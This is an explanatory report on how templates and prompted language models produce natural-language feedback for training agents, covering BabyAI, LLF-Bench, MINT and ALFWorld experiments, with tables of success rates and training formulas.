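# Templates and language models as sources of natural-language feedback for training agents

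## What is language feedback, and who or what writes it?

Language feedback is commentary on an agent's behaviour, used in training to improve that behaviour. An agent is any program that chooses actions in an environment, such as one that steers a simulated robot arm, moves a character through a text game or writes answers to questions. Trial-and-error training usually relies on numerical scores, which show how well an attempt went but not what went wrong, whereas language feedback can identify the mistake. Such training can take millions of attempts, too many for people to comment on, so researchers often generate feedback automatically, either from templates (fixed sentences with slots that a program fills in) or by prompting a language model.

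*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) introduces a two-dimensional grid world of rooms with balls, boxes, keys and doors in six colours. At each step, the agent receives the seven-by-seven patch of cells in front of it and a line of text describing its task, such as "put a yellow ball next to the green box". It then turns, moves forward, picks up an object, drops one or opens a door. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed, and training means changing that rule.

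In reinforcement learning, the environment also returns a number called the reward after each action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward over an episode, which is one attempt at the task from start to finish. BabyAI gives a nonzero reward only at the end of a successful episode, so its reward is sparse. An agent that finds the yellow ball, carries it across two rooms and drops it one cell short of the box scores 0, the same as an agent that spends the whole episode walking into a wall.

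In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded episodes, which may show poor play. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, call this setting harder than the usual one because the agent cannot explore and collect more experience.

### Instructions, hindsight and foresight

The line about the yellow ball is an instruction. It states the task and stays the same whatever the agent does, whereas feedback depends on what the agent did. *LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark with eight sets of problems ranging from poem writing to robot control, gives the agent instruction and feedback as separate pieces of text and never shows it the reward.

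Other authors use the terms more loosely. Xi, He and colleagues (2024) sometimes call their feedback "hindsight instructions" in *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The scripted "hints" in HomeGrid, a household grid world from *Learning to Model the World with Language* (2023), include both feedback, such as "No, turn around" when the agent is getting further from its goal, and information, such as a description of where an object is in the house.

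Xi and colleagues distinguish hindsight feedback, which comments on a past action ("You are getting too close to the enemy"), from foresight feedback, which advises on the next one ("You should go left to avoid the enemy on the right"). Cheng and colleagues divide each kind into positive and negative, so that a message can explain why a past action was good or bad, or suggest a future action to take or avoid. They add a fifth type that only states the reward in words ("You've received a reward of X."), which makes ordinary reinforcement learning a special case of learning from language.

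Foresight feedback is harder to write than hindsight criticism because the writer has to know a good next move, not just recognise that the last one was bad. Foresight feedback also leaves the agent less to work out. Xi and colleagues note that hindsight criticism helps by narrowing the search for the right action. In a world with half a dozen possible actions, a foresight message can simply name the right one.

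### What training does with a sentence

The most direct way to use a feedback sentence is to give it to the policy as an input. The policy chooses its next action from the observations, the past actions and the comments so far. During training it learns which actions tend to go with which comments, so nobody has to define what a phrase like "too close" means. However, the policy may come to depend on comments that stop once the agent is in use.

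Feedback can also be used to produce better examples for the policy to imitate. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), a language model drafts an output, receives feedback, and writes several refinements. The model is then trained on the refinement that incorporates the most feedback. *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (2024) applies the idea to agents that follow instructions, using a feedback model to identify desirable behaviour for the policy to imitate.

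Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, give a more recent version. A language model answers a prompt $x_0$, receives a critique (a free-form message about what is wrong with the answer), and writes a revision $y_1$ with the critique in view. Training then makes the revision more likely as a response to $x_0$ alone, with no critique present. Each revision pushes the policy $\pi$ in the direction

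$$(R(y_1) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x_0),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $b$ is the average reward of the *first* attempts. The choice of $b$ matters more than it looks. Suppose the critiques work so well that every revision is correct. Comparing each revision with the average revision would give zero every time, and the model would learn nothing from feedback that always works. Comparing with the first attempts keeps the signal alive until those are correct too. Song and colleagues went to this trouble because standard reinforcement learning over the whole exchange improved the second attempts and did little for the first. (They also trained the model to predict the critique itself, a use of feedback that fits none of the usual headings.)

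Finally, language feedback can be reduced to a number. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, imagine a household robot that hears "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen". Their method extracts a sentiment score $\zeta$ from the message and a vector $f$ that marks which features of the situation the message concerns. It then fits weights $w$ so that $f^\top w$ is close to $\zeta$. The weights estimate the speaker's reward function, which in this example gives being in the kitchen a negative value, and the robot can use them to plan. A preference label, which records only which of two outputs is better, keeps even less of what a critic might have said. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) typically collects these labels from a model rather than from people.

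In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) arrange training methods by how much each compresses feedback, from keeping critiques in full to reducing them to a single number. Compression discards the explanation, but keeping it is also risky, they warn, because a model that learns to follow critiques may follow wrong ones just as readily.

### The Decision Transformer and frozen sentence embeddings

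Several experiments with language feedback share two components. One is the Decision Transformer of Chen and colleagues, which treats an episode as a sequence and predicts the next action much as a language model predicts the next word. Each step contributes a state, an action and a return-to-go, the sum of rewards from that step to the end:

$$\hat{R}_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \cdots + r_T.$$

Within each step, the return-to-go comes first, then the state, then the action, so the model can use the first two to predict the third. The model is trained only to predict the recorded actions, but it also learns which actions go with high returns and which with low ones, so poor data need not produce a poor agent. At test time, the user sets a high desired return, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the agent acts. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with shortest paths on a graph, where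 every step away from the goal gives a reward of −1. They train the model only on random walks, and it produces optimal paths when they set the desired return as high as possible.

When the reward is sparse and comes only at the end of an episode, the undiscounted return-to-go has the same value at every step. It marks the episode as a success or a failure but doesn't show which step caused a failure. A sentence of feedback at each step can supply that information. Xi and colleagues add one as a fourth element alongside return, state and action, and put a description of the task at the front of the sequence.

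Later work has weakened the case for the Decision Transformer. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, discarded low-scoring episodes and trained a simpler network to imitate the rest, which matched or beat the Decision Transformer on sparse-reward tasks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that only the latest return-to-go matters for the prediction and that including the full history can hurt performance. Neither result concerns language, but they do mean that when adding feedback improves a Decision Transformer, the version without feedback may not have been a very strong baseline.

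The other component converts sentences of any length into embeddings, fixed-size lists of numbers that the policy can take as input. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) trained a network to give sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings. They trained it on about a million sentence pairs, labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. Across seven standard tests, embedding similarity had an average rank correlation of about 0.75 with human similarity ratings, compared with 0.55 for averaging the outputs of BERT, the language model it builds on.

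"Frozen" means that this network stays fixed while the agent trains. The agent learns how to respond to the embeddings the network produces, without learning English itself. This could help with varied wording, because an unfamiliar "well done" should have an embedding close to that of a familiar "great job" and lead to similar behaviour. The risk is that "go left" and "go right", which share most of their form and subject matter, may also have embeddings too close together for a policy to distinguish easily, since the network's general-purpose training doesn't guarantee enough separation. Xi and colleagues chose Sentence-BERT because they found it more sensitive to changes in the feedback.

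### Who writes the sentences

People are the obvious source of language feedback. Sumers and colleagues recruited 208 participants and paired them as teachers and learners in a game. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around coloured shapes of unknown value. The teacher could see each shape's value, which made it privileged information, meaning facts available to the source of feedback but hidden from the agent. Afterwards, the teacher typed whatever seemed useful. Teachers gave praise or criticism such as "Not a good move" in 63% of episodes, descriptions such as "I think Yellow is bad" in 34%, and statements of what the learner should have done in only 6%. They tended to start with descriptions and move to praise as the learner improved.

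The whole experiment produced 1,040 messages. By comparison, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimate that deep learning methods need hundreds of thousands of demonstrations or millions of reward queries for simulated language tasks.

A programmer writes a template, such as "Go {direction} to dodge the enemy {name}", and a condition for when it applies. The program then fills in the slots as often as training requires, which takes almost no computation per message. A prompted language model doesn't need a list of conditions, because it writes a comment based on a description of what the agent did.

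These sources differ in who or what controls the content of a message (what it conveys about the behaviour) and its wording. Xi and colleagues study nearly the same distinction under the names informativeness and diversity. Control of content and control of wording are most clearly separate when a language model only rewords templates. Xi and colleagues had GPT-4 turn "You are doing well so far" into variants such as "So far, so good, you're doing great!" and drew one at random at each step. The judgement of whether the agent was doing well came from comparing its action with an expert's, not from GPT-4. Cheng and colleagues get the same kind of variety by hand, with roughly 4 to 20 paraphrases of each message.

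| Source | What settles the content | What settles the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The person's judgment | The person |
| Template | A coded condition | The programmer's fixed sentence |
| Template with a paraphrase pool | A coded condition | A random draw from stored rewordings |
| Prompted language model | The model's judgment | The model |

So "we used a language model to generate the feedback" can refer to two quite different experiments. Only the feedback in the bottom row of the table is model-written in the full sense.

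### From synthetic language to the present question

Synthetic language was the norm in this field well before anyone used it for feedback. Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019) found in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* that most of the work they reviewed used language generated from a simple grammar and a limited vocabulary, often just templates such as "what colour is <object> in <room>". Researchers did this to get data easily and to keep the problems manageable. Even in work on following instructions, natural language was "still not the standard".

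Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues give much the same reasons for BabyAI. They wanted full control over what each sentence means and as much data as they needed. Their grammar fits on part of a page and generates $2.48 \times 10^{19}$ different instructions, but the wording varies very little because the grammar combines a few verbs, colours and objects and has one way of saying each thing. People can say the same thing in many ways, and Luketina and colleagues give the examples "fetch a stick", "return with a stick" and "grab a stick and come back". They argue that a system cannot cope with synonyms and paraphrases outside its training set without some transfer from wider language data.

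Their survey deals mainly with instructions, manuals and text games, so it is only indirect evidence about feedback. There was less work on feedback to survey. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues compared their benchmark with sixteen other environments and listed only one that provided natural-language comments on the agent's behaviour. A language model wrote those comments.

In *Is Feedback All You Need?*, McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2023) added templated feedback to BabyAI and fed it to a modified Decision Transformer. One of their suggestions for future work was "replacing templates with more diverse language, e.g. generated with LLM prompting", similar to RLAIF. They thought this could provide the flexibility and scale needed for a wider range of tasks, actions and observations, still without human involvement.

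The suggestion combines two changes, more diverse language and a new range of tasks. If more diverse language only means more ways of saying what the templates already convey, a pool of paraphrases would be enough. But new tasks need new content. A rule about walking into walls doesn't help a robot arm that has picked up the wrong tool, however the rule is phrased. Either someone has to write new rules for the arm, or a model has to judge its behaviour, and the model can make mistakes about what happened that a correctly coded rule would not.

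## How does a template turn behaviour into feedback?

BabyAI's simulator records every cell in the grid, the direction the agent is facing and whatever it is carrying. A program can use that record to check directly whether an action worked, even though the agent can see only a few cells ahead. McCallum and colleagues built their feedback on such checks. After each action, the program runs through a list of conditions. If one of them holds, the program fills in the object names in the sentence attached to it and passes the result to the agent. The same action in the same situation always produces the same sentence.

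### Task Feedback and Rule Feedback

The conditions come in two sets. Task Feedback reports progress towards the goal, and its conditions concern the effect of an action, such as whether the agent is now holding the right object. It has five templates, one for each type of sub-goal. Rule Feedback has 17 templates and covers actions that can't have any effect, such as walking into a wall or picking up a door. Here is one row from each set:

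| Set | Action | Condition | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Feedback | Move forward or turn | The cell in front contains the goal object | "Fantastic! You've completed {a part of} your task by going to {goal}." |
| Rule Feedback | Toggle (the action that opens things) | The cell in front contains an object other than a box | "That won't work here. You can't open {object type}s." |

The words "a part of" appear only while some of the task remains. When no condition holds, the agent receives a constant string, "No feedback available.", so the policy always has some text as input.

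Take the instruction "put a yellow ball next to the green box". A short successful episode might go like this:

| Action | What the program finds | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | The agent is facing a wall | "Not a good idea! You can't move forward while you're facing the wall." |
| Turn left | No condition holds | "No feedback available." |
| Forward | A yellow ball is now in front of the agent | "Fantastic! You've completed a part of your task by going to a yellow ball." |
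| Pick up | The agent is now carrying the ball | "Great job! You've completed a part of your task by picking up a yellow ball." |
| Forward | The cell in front is now next to the green box | "That's right! You've completed a part of your task by going next to the green box." |
| Drop | The ball is now next to the box | "That's right! You've completed your task by going next to the green box." |

The last message is slightly wrong, since the agent has just put something down. McCallum and colleagues list the same sentence for the final two sub-goals, which may be a copying error in their appendix.

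Now suppose the agent drops the ball one cell too early, as in the failed episode at the start of this report. Dropping a ball onto an empty cell is a legal move, so Rule Feedback doesn't apply. The ball isn't next to the box, so Task Feedback doesn't apply either. The agent gets "No feedback available." at the step where it made its mistake. It still has more information than a sparse reward would give, because two earlier messages confirmed that it found the right ball and picked it up.

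### How many sentences can a template produce?

BabyAI's six colours and four types of object make 24 descriptions such as "a yellow ball". The "going to" template can include or omit "a part of", so it yields 48 sentences. Some levels also identify an object by one of four locations, such as "on your left", which raises the total to 240. The "picking up" template yields only 36 sentences without locations because the agent can't pick up doors.

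Rule Feedback varies even less. Thirteen of its 17 templates have no slots, so each produces only one sentence. The template for trying a locked door with the wrong key produces the most sentences. It names the colours of the key and the door, which must differ, so the six possible colours give 30 sentences. Together, the 17 templates produce between 50 and 70 sentences, depending on whether one of the slots includes an object's colour.

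The sentences in these counts each convey a different fact, so an agent trained on them never has to learn that two sentences can mean the same thing.

### What the feedback did for the agents

McCallum and colleagues tested this feedback on eight BabyAI levels, four set in a single room and four in mazes. They recorded episodes of an agent acting at random and trained small Decision Transformers on the recordings. They tested the models on the same kinds of task as the training data and on tasks with features held out of training, including certain goal objects, starting positions, goal locations and room sizes. They measured goal-condition success, which gives partial credit for completing some of a task's sub-goals.

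One baseline agent received only a desired return and another received only the instruction. The other agents also had feedback during training, or had feedback in place of both. The scores below are for agents acting without feedback at test time, as percentages:

| Input in training | Single room, familiar | Maze, familiar | Single room, held-out | Maze, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired return | 34.3 | 28.5 | 34.3 | 24.4 |
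| Return + Task Feedback | 41.8 | 28.5 | 41.1 | 23.8 |
| Return + Rule Feedback | 42.9 | 23.6 | 39.0 | 23.3 |
| Return + both | 42.4 | 25.6 | 40.8 | 22.7 |
| Instruction | 29.8 | 23.1 | 33.1 | 20.2 |
| Instruction + Task Feedback | 25.9 | 24.4 | 27.0 | 22.3 |
| Instruction + Rule Feedback | 33.1 | 31.1 | 33.1 | 24.6 |
| Instruction + both | 34.1 | 27.4 | 33.4 | 24.9 |
| Feedback only | 35.8 | 27.0 | 37.2 | 26.0 |

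Feedback helped most in single rooms when the agent also had a desired return. But most of the roughly eight-point gain on familiar tasks came from GoToObj, the simplest level, in which the agent has to reach the only object in a room. Adding both kinds of feedback raised the score there from 39.8% to 65.6%. The average gain on the other three single-room levels was 2.3 points.

Feedback clearly lowered scores in two cases. Adding Rule Feedback to the desired return lowered them on all four familiar maze levels. Adding Task Feedback to the instruction lowered them in single rooms, and cut the score on one level with held-out features from 48.9% to 24.9%. It's hard to see a principle behind these results, especially since Rule Feedback gave the biggest improvement in familiar mazes when the agent had the instruction instead of the return.

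Many of the smaller differences between levels could be sampling noise, but the jump on GoToObj is far too big for that. The GoToObj percentages for familiar tasks are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 test episodes per agent. With that few episodes, the standard error of the gap between two agents on one level would be around six points. McCallum and colleagues presented this work as a workshop poster, and it is best read as a first exploration.

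The most surprising result is in the last row, where the feedback-only agent beat the instruction-only agent in every column despite having no instruction, no desired return and, at test time, no live feedback. It did particularly well when the goal was in an unfamiliar location, scoring 43.6% against the instruction-only agent's 33.8%, though it did slightly worse in rooms of unfamiliar sizes. If an agent can do this without knowing its task, following instructions can't account for much of any agent's score.

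### Why live feedback often didn't help

McCallum and colleagues also gave the feedback-only agent its messages at test time. Its average score fell by 2.3 points on familiar tasks and 5.0 points on held-out ones. On GoToObj, the drops were 18.8 and 28.4 points. There were exceptions, such as a gain of 6.4 points on held-out versions of GoToLocal, a single-room level with several objects.

The training data probably explain this. A Decision Transformer imitates its recordings, and these come from an agent that acted at random, ignoring both the feedback and the instruction. The recordings therefore contain no examples of an agent responding to either. The desired return is different because it depends on how the recorded episode turned out, so the model can use it to identify useful actions even among random ones.

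The timing of the feedback is also a problem. In GoToObj, the agent receives praise only when it reaches the object, which ends the episode, so the only messages it can use while acting are those about failed moves. None of this explains the puzzling part of the result, which is that *training* with feedback helps an agent that acts without it.

McCallum, Parekh and Suglia (2025) later used better data in *FOSSIL*. They recorded a planner that finds near-optimal routes, then made some of the recordings worse by replacing many of its moves with random ones. After a bad random move, the planner's next move corrected it where necessary, so these recordings do show what to do after a mistake. The agents came to depend on live feedback, and the performance of those trained on language alone collapsed without it. Agents that also received numerical rewards and learned to predict their own feedback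 kept 70–80% of their performance. The change in data may help explain why these results differ from those of 2023, but the agents were also much larger and could use whole episodes as context.

### Is it the sentence or the condition that helps?

The 2023 experiment couldn't settle this because it compared feedback during the episode with a reward that came only at the end. Any advantage for language might have come only from more frequent information. For *FOSSIL*, McCallum and colleagues kept the Rule Feedback templates unchanged and extended Task Feedback to criticise interactions with the wrong object. They also used the same checks to produce numerical rewards. The agent received a share of the final reward for each completed sub-goal and lost 0.01 for each failed action.

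The test used combinations of colour and shape that were absent from training. With the imperfect recordings and no feedback, agents succeeded 15.1% of the time. Feedback in sentences raised this to 68.0%, and feedback in numbers raised it to 69.6%. In a preliminary test, agents trained with BabyAI's original end-of-episode reward succeeded 13.7% of the time, barely better than with no reward.

Most of the benefit in this setting came from checking each action, and it made little difference whether the agent received the result as a sentence or a number. Agents given sentences did worse than those given numbers when goals were in unfamiliar locations (13.8% against 19.7%), and McCallum and colleagues suspect that the agents had trouble connecting spatial phrases to what they saw. A sentence can carry information that a single number can't, such as the colour of the key the agent needs. But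 an agent in a small grid world has few chances to use this information, since it can usually see the key and the door itself.

### Templates beyond the grid world

LLF-Bench applies the same method to a wider range of problems. Cheng and colleagues sort its five types of message into three groups taken from education research: assessments of current performance, explanations of past behaviour and suggestions for future behaviour. An experimenter can switch on any combination of these, or have the program send a random mixture at each step. The experimenter can then test, for example, whether an agent learns faster from explanations than from suggestions, with the rest of the task unchanged.

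The sentences are simple, but the programs that fill them in can do a fair amount of computation. For poems, the program looks up syllable counts in a pronouncing dictionary and comments on each line. For numerical optimisation, where the agent searches for the lowest value of an unknown function, it calculates the function's gradient and describes it in words. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a house, it uses an optimal solution to the episode, which is privileged information. Feedback in the parking task includes assessments and explanations but no suggestions. A program can easily detect that a car has hit something or moved further from its space, but recommending how to steer next would require a working parking controller.

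LLF-Bench also varies its wording by drawing on sets of paraphrases, some of which came from ChatGPT and GPT-4. It does this partly because language models can react very differently to sentences with the same meaning, so an agent that scores well with one wording might score worse with another. The variation also keeps developers from tuning an agent's prompt to the benchmark's exact text. In some tasks, LLF-Bench shuffles hidden features between episodes, such as which rooms connect to which, so that an agent can't succeed by memorising answers.

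### The case for templates

The strongest reason to use a template is that its author knows exactly what each message means and when it is true. If the agent tries a red key in a blue door, the message always has both colours right, because the program reads them from the simulator. The programmer can still make mistakes, as the odd "going next to" message suggests, but anyone can find them by reading the templates, and correcting one line fixes the mistake everywhere. An error message from a program that fails to run has much the same advantages.

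Templates are also repeatable. LLF-Bench varies its wording at random, but the experimenter can seed the generator so that two agents face the same sequence of random choices. Cheng and colleagues contrast this with MINT, a benchmark that prompts a language model to play a user giving feedback. They object that MINT's approach costs more, makes evaluations less consistent, and still has difficulty representing the variety of human feedback. The low cost of templates matters most when training involves a message at every step of thousands of episodes.

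For research, control over the feedback may matter more than its cost. In *FOSSIL*, McCallum and colleagues could compare feedback given as sentences with feedback given as numbers because the same checks produced both. If a language model had written the sentences, its mistakes would have affected only that side of the comparison, and they give this as a reason for avoiding model-written feedback.

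Template feedback requires a simulator whose state a program can read. In a grid world, a program can look up whether the cell in front of the agent contains a locked blue door, but a robot in a kitchen has only camera images and sensor readings. McCallum and colleagues expect that step-by-step feedback in many physical settings will require human annotators or sophisticated reward models, and they suggest that models that process both images and text could eventually provide it.

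## How does a prompted language model write feedback?

A language model can comment on behaviour that nobody has coded a check for. Systems differ widely in how much of the comment the model decides, from only the wording to the whole verdict.

Take an agent in ALFWorld whose task is to put a clean lettuce in the fridge. It picks up a lettuce from the dining table, carries it to the fridge and puts it inside without washing it. The game allows the move, so no error message appears, but the task remains unfinished. A language model could contribute to the feedback on that move in five ways, listed here from the least freedom to the most, with a cheaper substitute at the end:

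| Design | What the model receives | What it produces | Model calls | What backs the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase pool | A template | Rewordings to store | A few per template, before training | The coded condition |
| Live rewording | Facts from coded checks | A message, or silence | One per step | Coded checks, but only for the facts supplied |
| Critique with the solution | The attempt and a correct solution | A critique | One per step | The solution, which the model may misread |
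| Critique without the solution | The attempt | A critique | One per step, or fewer on request | Only the model's judgement |
| Small trained critic | The attempt | A mark or a critique | Large model: one batch in advance, if any. Small model: one per step or on request | The large model's judgement, or the agent's later success |

(The messages about the lettuce below are invented examples.)

### Rewording templates in advance

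Suppose a program has access to an expert planner, and the agent puts the lettuce in the fridge when the expert would have gone to the sink. The program detects the difference and picks the template for a bad action: "Putting the lettuce in the fridge was a bad move." It then draws a rewording from the pool, such as "The fridge was the wrong choice for that lettuce." The language model wrote these rewordings in advance, as GPT-4 did for the pool that Xi and colleagues built. The number of calls to the model depends on the number of templates, so a million extra episodes require no more calls.

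The feedback matches the result of the coded comparison as long as every rewording keeps the meaning, which a person can check by reading the pool once. But the comparison only shows that the agent's action differed from what the expert would have done. If two routes to the sink are equally short, "bad move" may be false however the model phrases it.

### Rewording facts at every step

To make the feedback in their tests more like a person's, Xi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the true state of the environment, the history of the episode and the templated hindsight and foresight sentences at each step. GPT-4 could rephrase, combine or shorten the templated sentences, or give no feedback.

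In the lettuce example, the program indicates that putting the lettuce in the fridge was a mistake and that the next move should be to take it out. GPT-4 might combine these into "Oops, get that lettuce back out", or give only the advice. Writing feedback this way takes one GPT-4 call per step. ALFWorld demonstrations average about 20 steps, according to *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, so a thousand training episodes would need about 20,000 calls. Xi and colleagues trained on the stored pool instead.

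Code still establishes the facts, but the model is not guaranteed to report them accurately. If it doesn't mention a mistake, it could mislead an agent that has learned to expect criticism. Because the prompt includes the true state, the model could also add a remark that no coded check supports.

### Critiquing with the solution in view

A language model that writes its own critique has to judge the attempt, and it can use a correct solution for comparison. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) included this option in MINT, their benchmark for language models that solve problems over several turns. GPT-4 plays an expert who comments on each turn. Its prompt contains an example of good feedback, a list of the agent's tools, the attempt so far and a slot for the correct solution, with the instruction "please DO NOT disclose the correct solution to the assistant" beside it. GPT-4 is also instructed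 to give concise, constructive comments, like a teacher guiding a student towards the answer.

If the prompt included the solution to the lettuce task, it would show GPT-4 that the agent should have used the sink. Following the instruction not to reveal the solution, GPT-4 might write, "This is BAD. Read the task again and check whether the lettuce is ready for the fridge." That instruction is easy to follow for a maths problem with a single answer, but harder here because "Wash the lettuce" is both sensible advice and a step of the solution.

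By default, the slot contains only the words "NOT GIVEN". Wang and colleagues filled it in a separate experiment, with GPT-3.5 as the agent. GPT-3.5 read the comments as it worked and did no training on them. These are its success rates, as percentages:

| Feedback from GPT-4 | Household tasks | Reasoning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 36.3 | 29.4 |
| Without the solution | 66.4 | 49.7 | 39.0 |
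| With the solution | 32.8 | 53.1 | 47.8 |

Giving GPT-4 the solution made its comments more useful for reasoning and code, but worse than no comments for household tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 became confused when the agent's actions differed from the solution's. Their sample solution makes this plausible. To put two pepper shakers in a drawer, it visits three shelves in order, then opens and closes a drawer. Another successful attempt could skip several of these steps, and a critic comparing the two line by line would count the skipped steps as errors.

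A more recent system got the opposite result. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained agents for online shopping and customer service on critiques from Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model. In the customer-service tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes flight bookings or retail orders. The critic receives privileged information: the reference actions, the grading criteria and the customer's hidden scenario. It reviews the agent's turns one at a time, and when it finds a mistake, it writes a one-sentence reason and the correct action. In the lettuce example, it would write something like "I put the lettuce in the fridge before washing it. Instead: go to the sink."

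The critique is in the first person because the agent learns to write it. Let $h_t$ be the history before the mistake, $a_t$ the mistaken action, and $\rho$ a fixed message that a coach has flagged the action. Training makes the critique $c_t$ and the corrected action $\tilde{a}_t$ more likely as a continuation:

$$(h_t,\ a_t,\ \rho) \;\longrightarrow\; (c_t,\ \tilde{a}_t).$$

When the critic approves an action, the agent trains to repeat it, with a tenth of the weight. No critic is present at test time. The table gives success rates on customer service for three small agents, as percentages:

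| Training | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 42.4 | 47.8 |
| Corrected actions only | 35.9 | 49.7 | 52.1 |
| Critiques and corrections, critic without privileged information | 34.2 | 44.7 | 57.7 |
| Critiques and corrections, critic with privileged information | 46.6 | 52.1 | 60.3 |

Removing the critic's privileged information lowered performance by 7.5 points on average. For the two Gemma agents, critiques written without this information helped less than corrected actions alone from a critic that had it. Adding critiques to corrected actions raised performance by an average of 8.4 points across all eight pairings of agent and environment, though one pairing gained 27 points and the other seven gained under 6 on average.

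Nobody has directly tested why the solution would help here and hurt in MINT, and the models are three years apart. But Zeng and colleagues' customer-service prompt addresses the problem Wang and colleagues suspected by instructing the critic to approve any harmless or recoverable variation and flag only errors that affect the outcome.

The two prompts also withhold different information. In the shopping tasks, the critic gives the corrected action word for word, which MINT forbids, but it mustn't use words such as "gold" or "target" or give reasons that the agent couldn't know from the screen. It can object that a search left out the requested colour, since the colour is in the customer's request. The restriction makes sense for an agent that will write such critiques itself, because training it on reasons it couldn't know would teach it to make them up.

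### Critiquing without the solution

When the solution slot in MINT's prompt is empty, GPT-4 must infer the mistake from the task and the attempt. The lettuce mistake is easy to spot because the task includes the word "clean". If the agent were still looking for the lettuce, GPT-4 could suggest likely places but couldn't tell it which cabinet to open.

Nothing outside the model ensures that its critique is correct. In a sample transcript from Wang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 has to find the product of the roots of $x^3 - 3x - 5 = 0$, which is 5. It gets the sign of the constant term wrong and arrives at −5. GPT-4 praises the work and recommends submitting it. After an automatic check rejects the answer, GPT-4 attributes the error to the formula and recommends another, but the two are identical for a cubic equation. Its comment happens to include the constant term with the right sign, so GPT-3.5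 reaches 5 despite the wrong diagnosis.

The effect of feedback depends heavily on which model writes it, and a model that is good at a task doesn't necessarily give useful feedback on it. Wang and colleagues had seven models comment on GPT-3.5's work. GPT-4's comments raised GPT-3.5's overall success rate by 15.2 points but did not improve GPT-4's own. Comments from a version of GPT-3.5 with a longer context lowered GPT-3.5's rate by 10.4 points, while those from CodeLlama-34B-Instruct, the weakest problem-solver of the seven, raised it by 3.2.

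*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets et al., 2026) tried the same thing in ALFWorld with newer models. The critic receives the task, the actions so far, the current observation and the list of permitted actions. It returns a short analysis and advice, and its prompt forbids it to write out commands or a complete plan. The agent decides when to ask for a critique, up to three times per episode. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, the success rate was 23.8% without a critic, 20.2% with a second copy of Qwen3-4B as the critic, and 30.2% with the much larger Kimi K3 as the critic. The difference between the first two rates could be noise.

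A critic without the solution can still look things up. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), the critic is itself an agent, working in a copy of the software environment. It is instructed to use its tools to check the work against the live state of the app, without changing anything, and then to write a critique, a verdict and, if necessary, a better next step. In the kitchen, such a critic could open the fridge and examine the lettuce before commenting. Each critique may take several model calls, and the model can still misinterpret what it finds, but it no longer has to rely on the agent's account.

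### Training a small model to replace the large one

Calling a large model at every step is expensive when an agent trains for thousands of episodes. The method in *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* needs only one batch of judgements from GPT-4.

The method starts with a policy that imitates recorded demonstrations. The policy attempts some tasks, and a program turns each attempt into text. In ALFWorld, the program fills sentence templates with information from the game's state. In Touchdown, an agent follows directions through Google Street View. An image-and-text model called CLIP first matches patches of the street view to phrases such as "a white van", and a template then arranges the matches by direction.

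GPT-4 then gets a prompt with up to 20 steps and must judge whether the player is on the right track and, if so, which steps helped. It should list picking up the lettuce but not putting it in the fridge while it is still dirty. A model with 770 million parameters learns from these answers to judge whether a single step is productive. GPT-4 has no further role after that. The policy makes new attempts, the small model marks the productive steps, and the policy trains to imitate only those steps and the original demonstrations.

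The policy receives only one bit per step and no text, so the small model works more like a filter than a source of language feedback. The researchers also trained a version that explains its marks, and it was almost as accurate.

In the main comparison method, GPT-4 suggests actions for the policy to imitate, using the same number of output tokens. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in test environments. ScienceWorld is a text game about simple science experiments.

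| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 62.6 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
| With actions suggested by GPT-4 | 56.0 | 39.0 | 58.0 |
| With steps marked by the small model | 64.1 | 47.1 | 59.7 |
| With marked steps, plus one round in the test environments | 74.6 | 49.3 | 62.8 |

GPT-4's suggestions made the policy worse in two of the three environments. ScienceWorld offers about 1,900 plausible actions at each step, and it's easier to recognise a helpful one than to come up with it. The marks alone improved the policy by only 1.3 to 2.2 points. The big improvement in ALFWorld came when the policy practised in the test environments while the small model marked its steps. The other methods had no such practice, so the last row isn't directly comparable with the others, but it shows that the small model's marks are useful in environments it hasn't trained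 on.

The small model can only be as reliable as its teacher, GPT-4, and a small manual check found that some of GPT-4's marks were wrong. The small model reproduced GPT-4's marks well in ALFWorld, with an F1 score (a measure of agreement, up to 100) of 93, but poorly in Touchdown, with a score of 44.

Polezhaev and colleagues avoid the teacher altogether. They pause an episode at a random step and have a small critic write 16 critiques. The agent then continues from the same point once with each critique, and the critic receives a reward $R_i$ of 1 if the agent finishes the task and 0 if it doesn't. Training makes each critique more or less likely according to how it compares with the others:

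$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average of the 16 rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. Only the critic changes, and the agent still consults it at test time. In ALFWorld, this raised the agent's success rate to 49.7%, well above the 30.2% it reached with Kimi K3's advice. The critic had trained on just three of the six types of household task, none of which involved washing anything.

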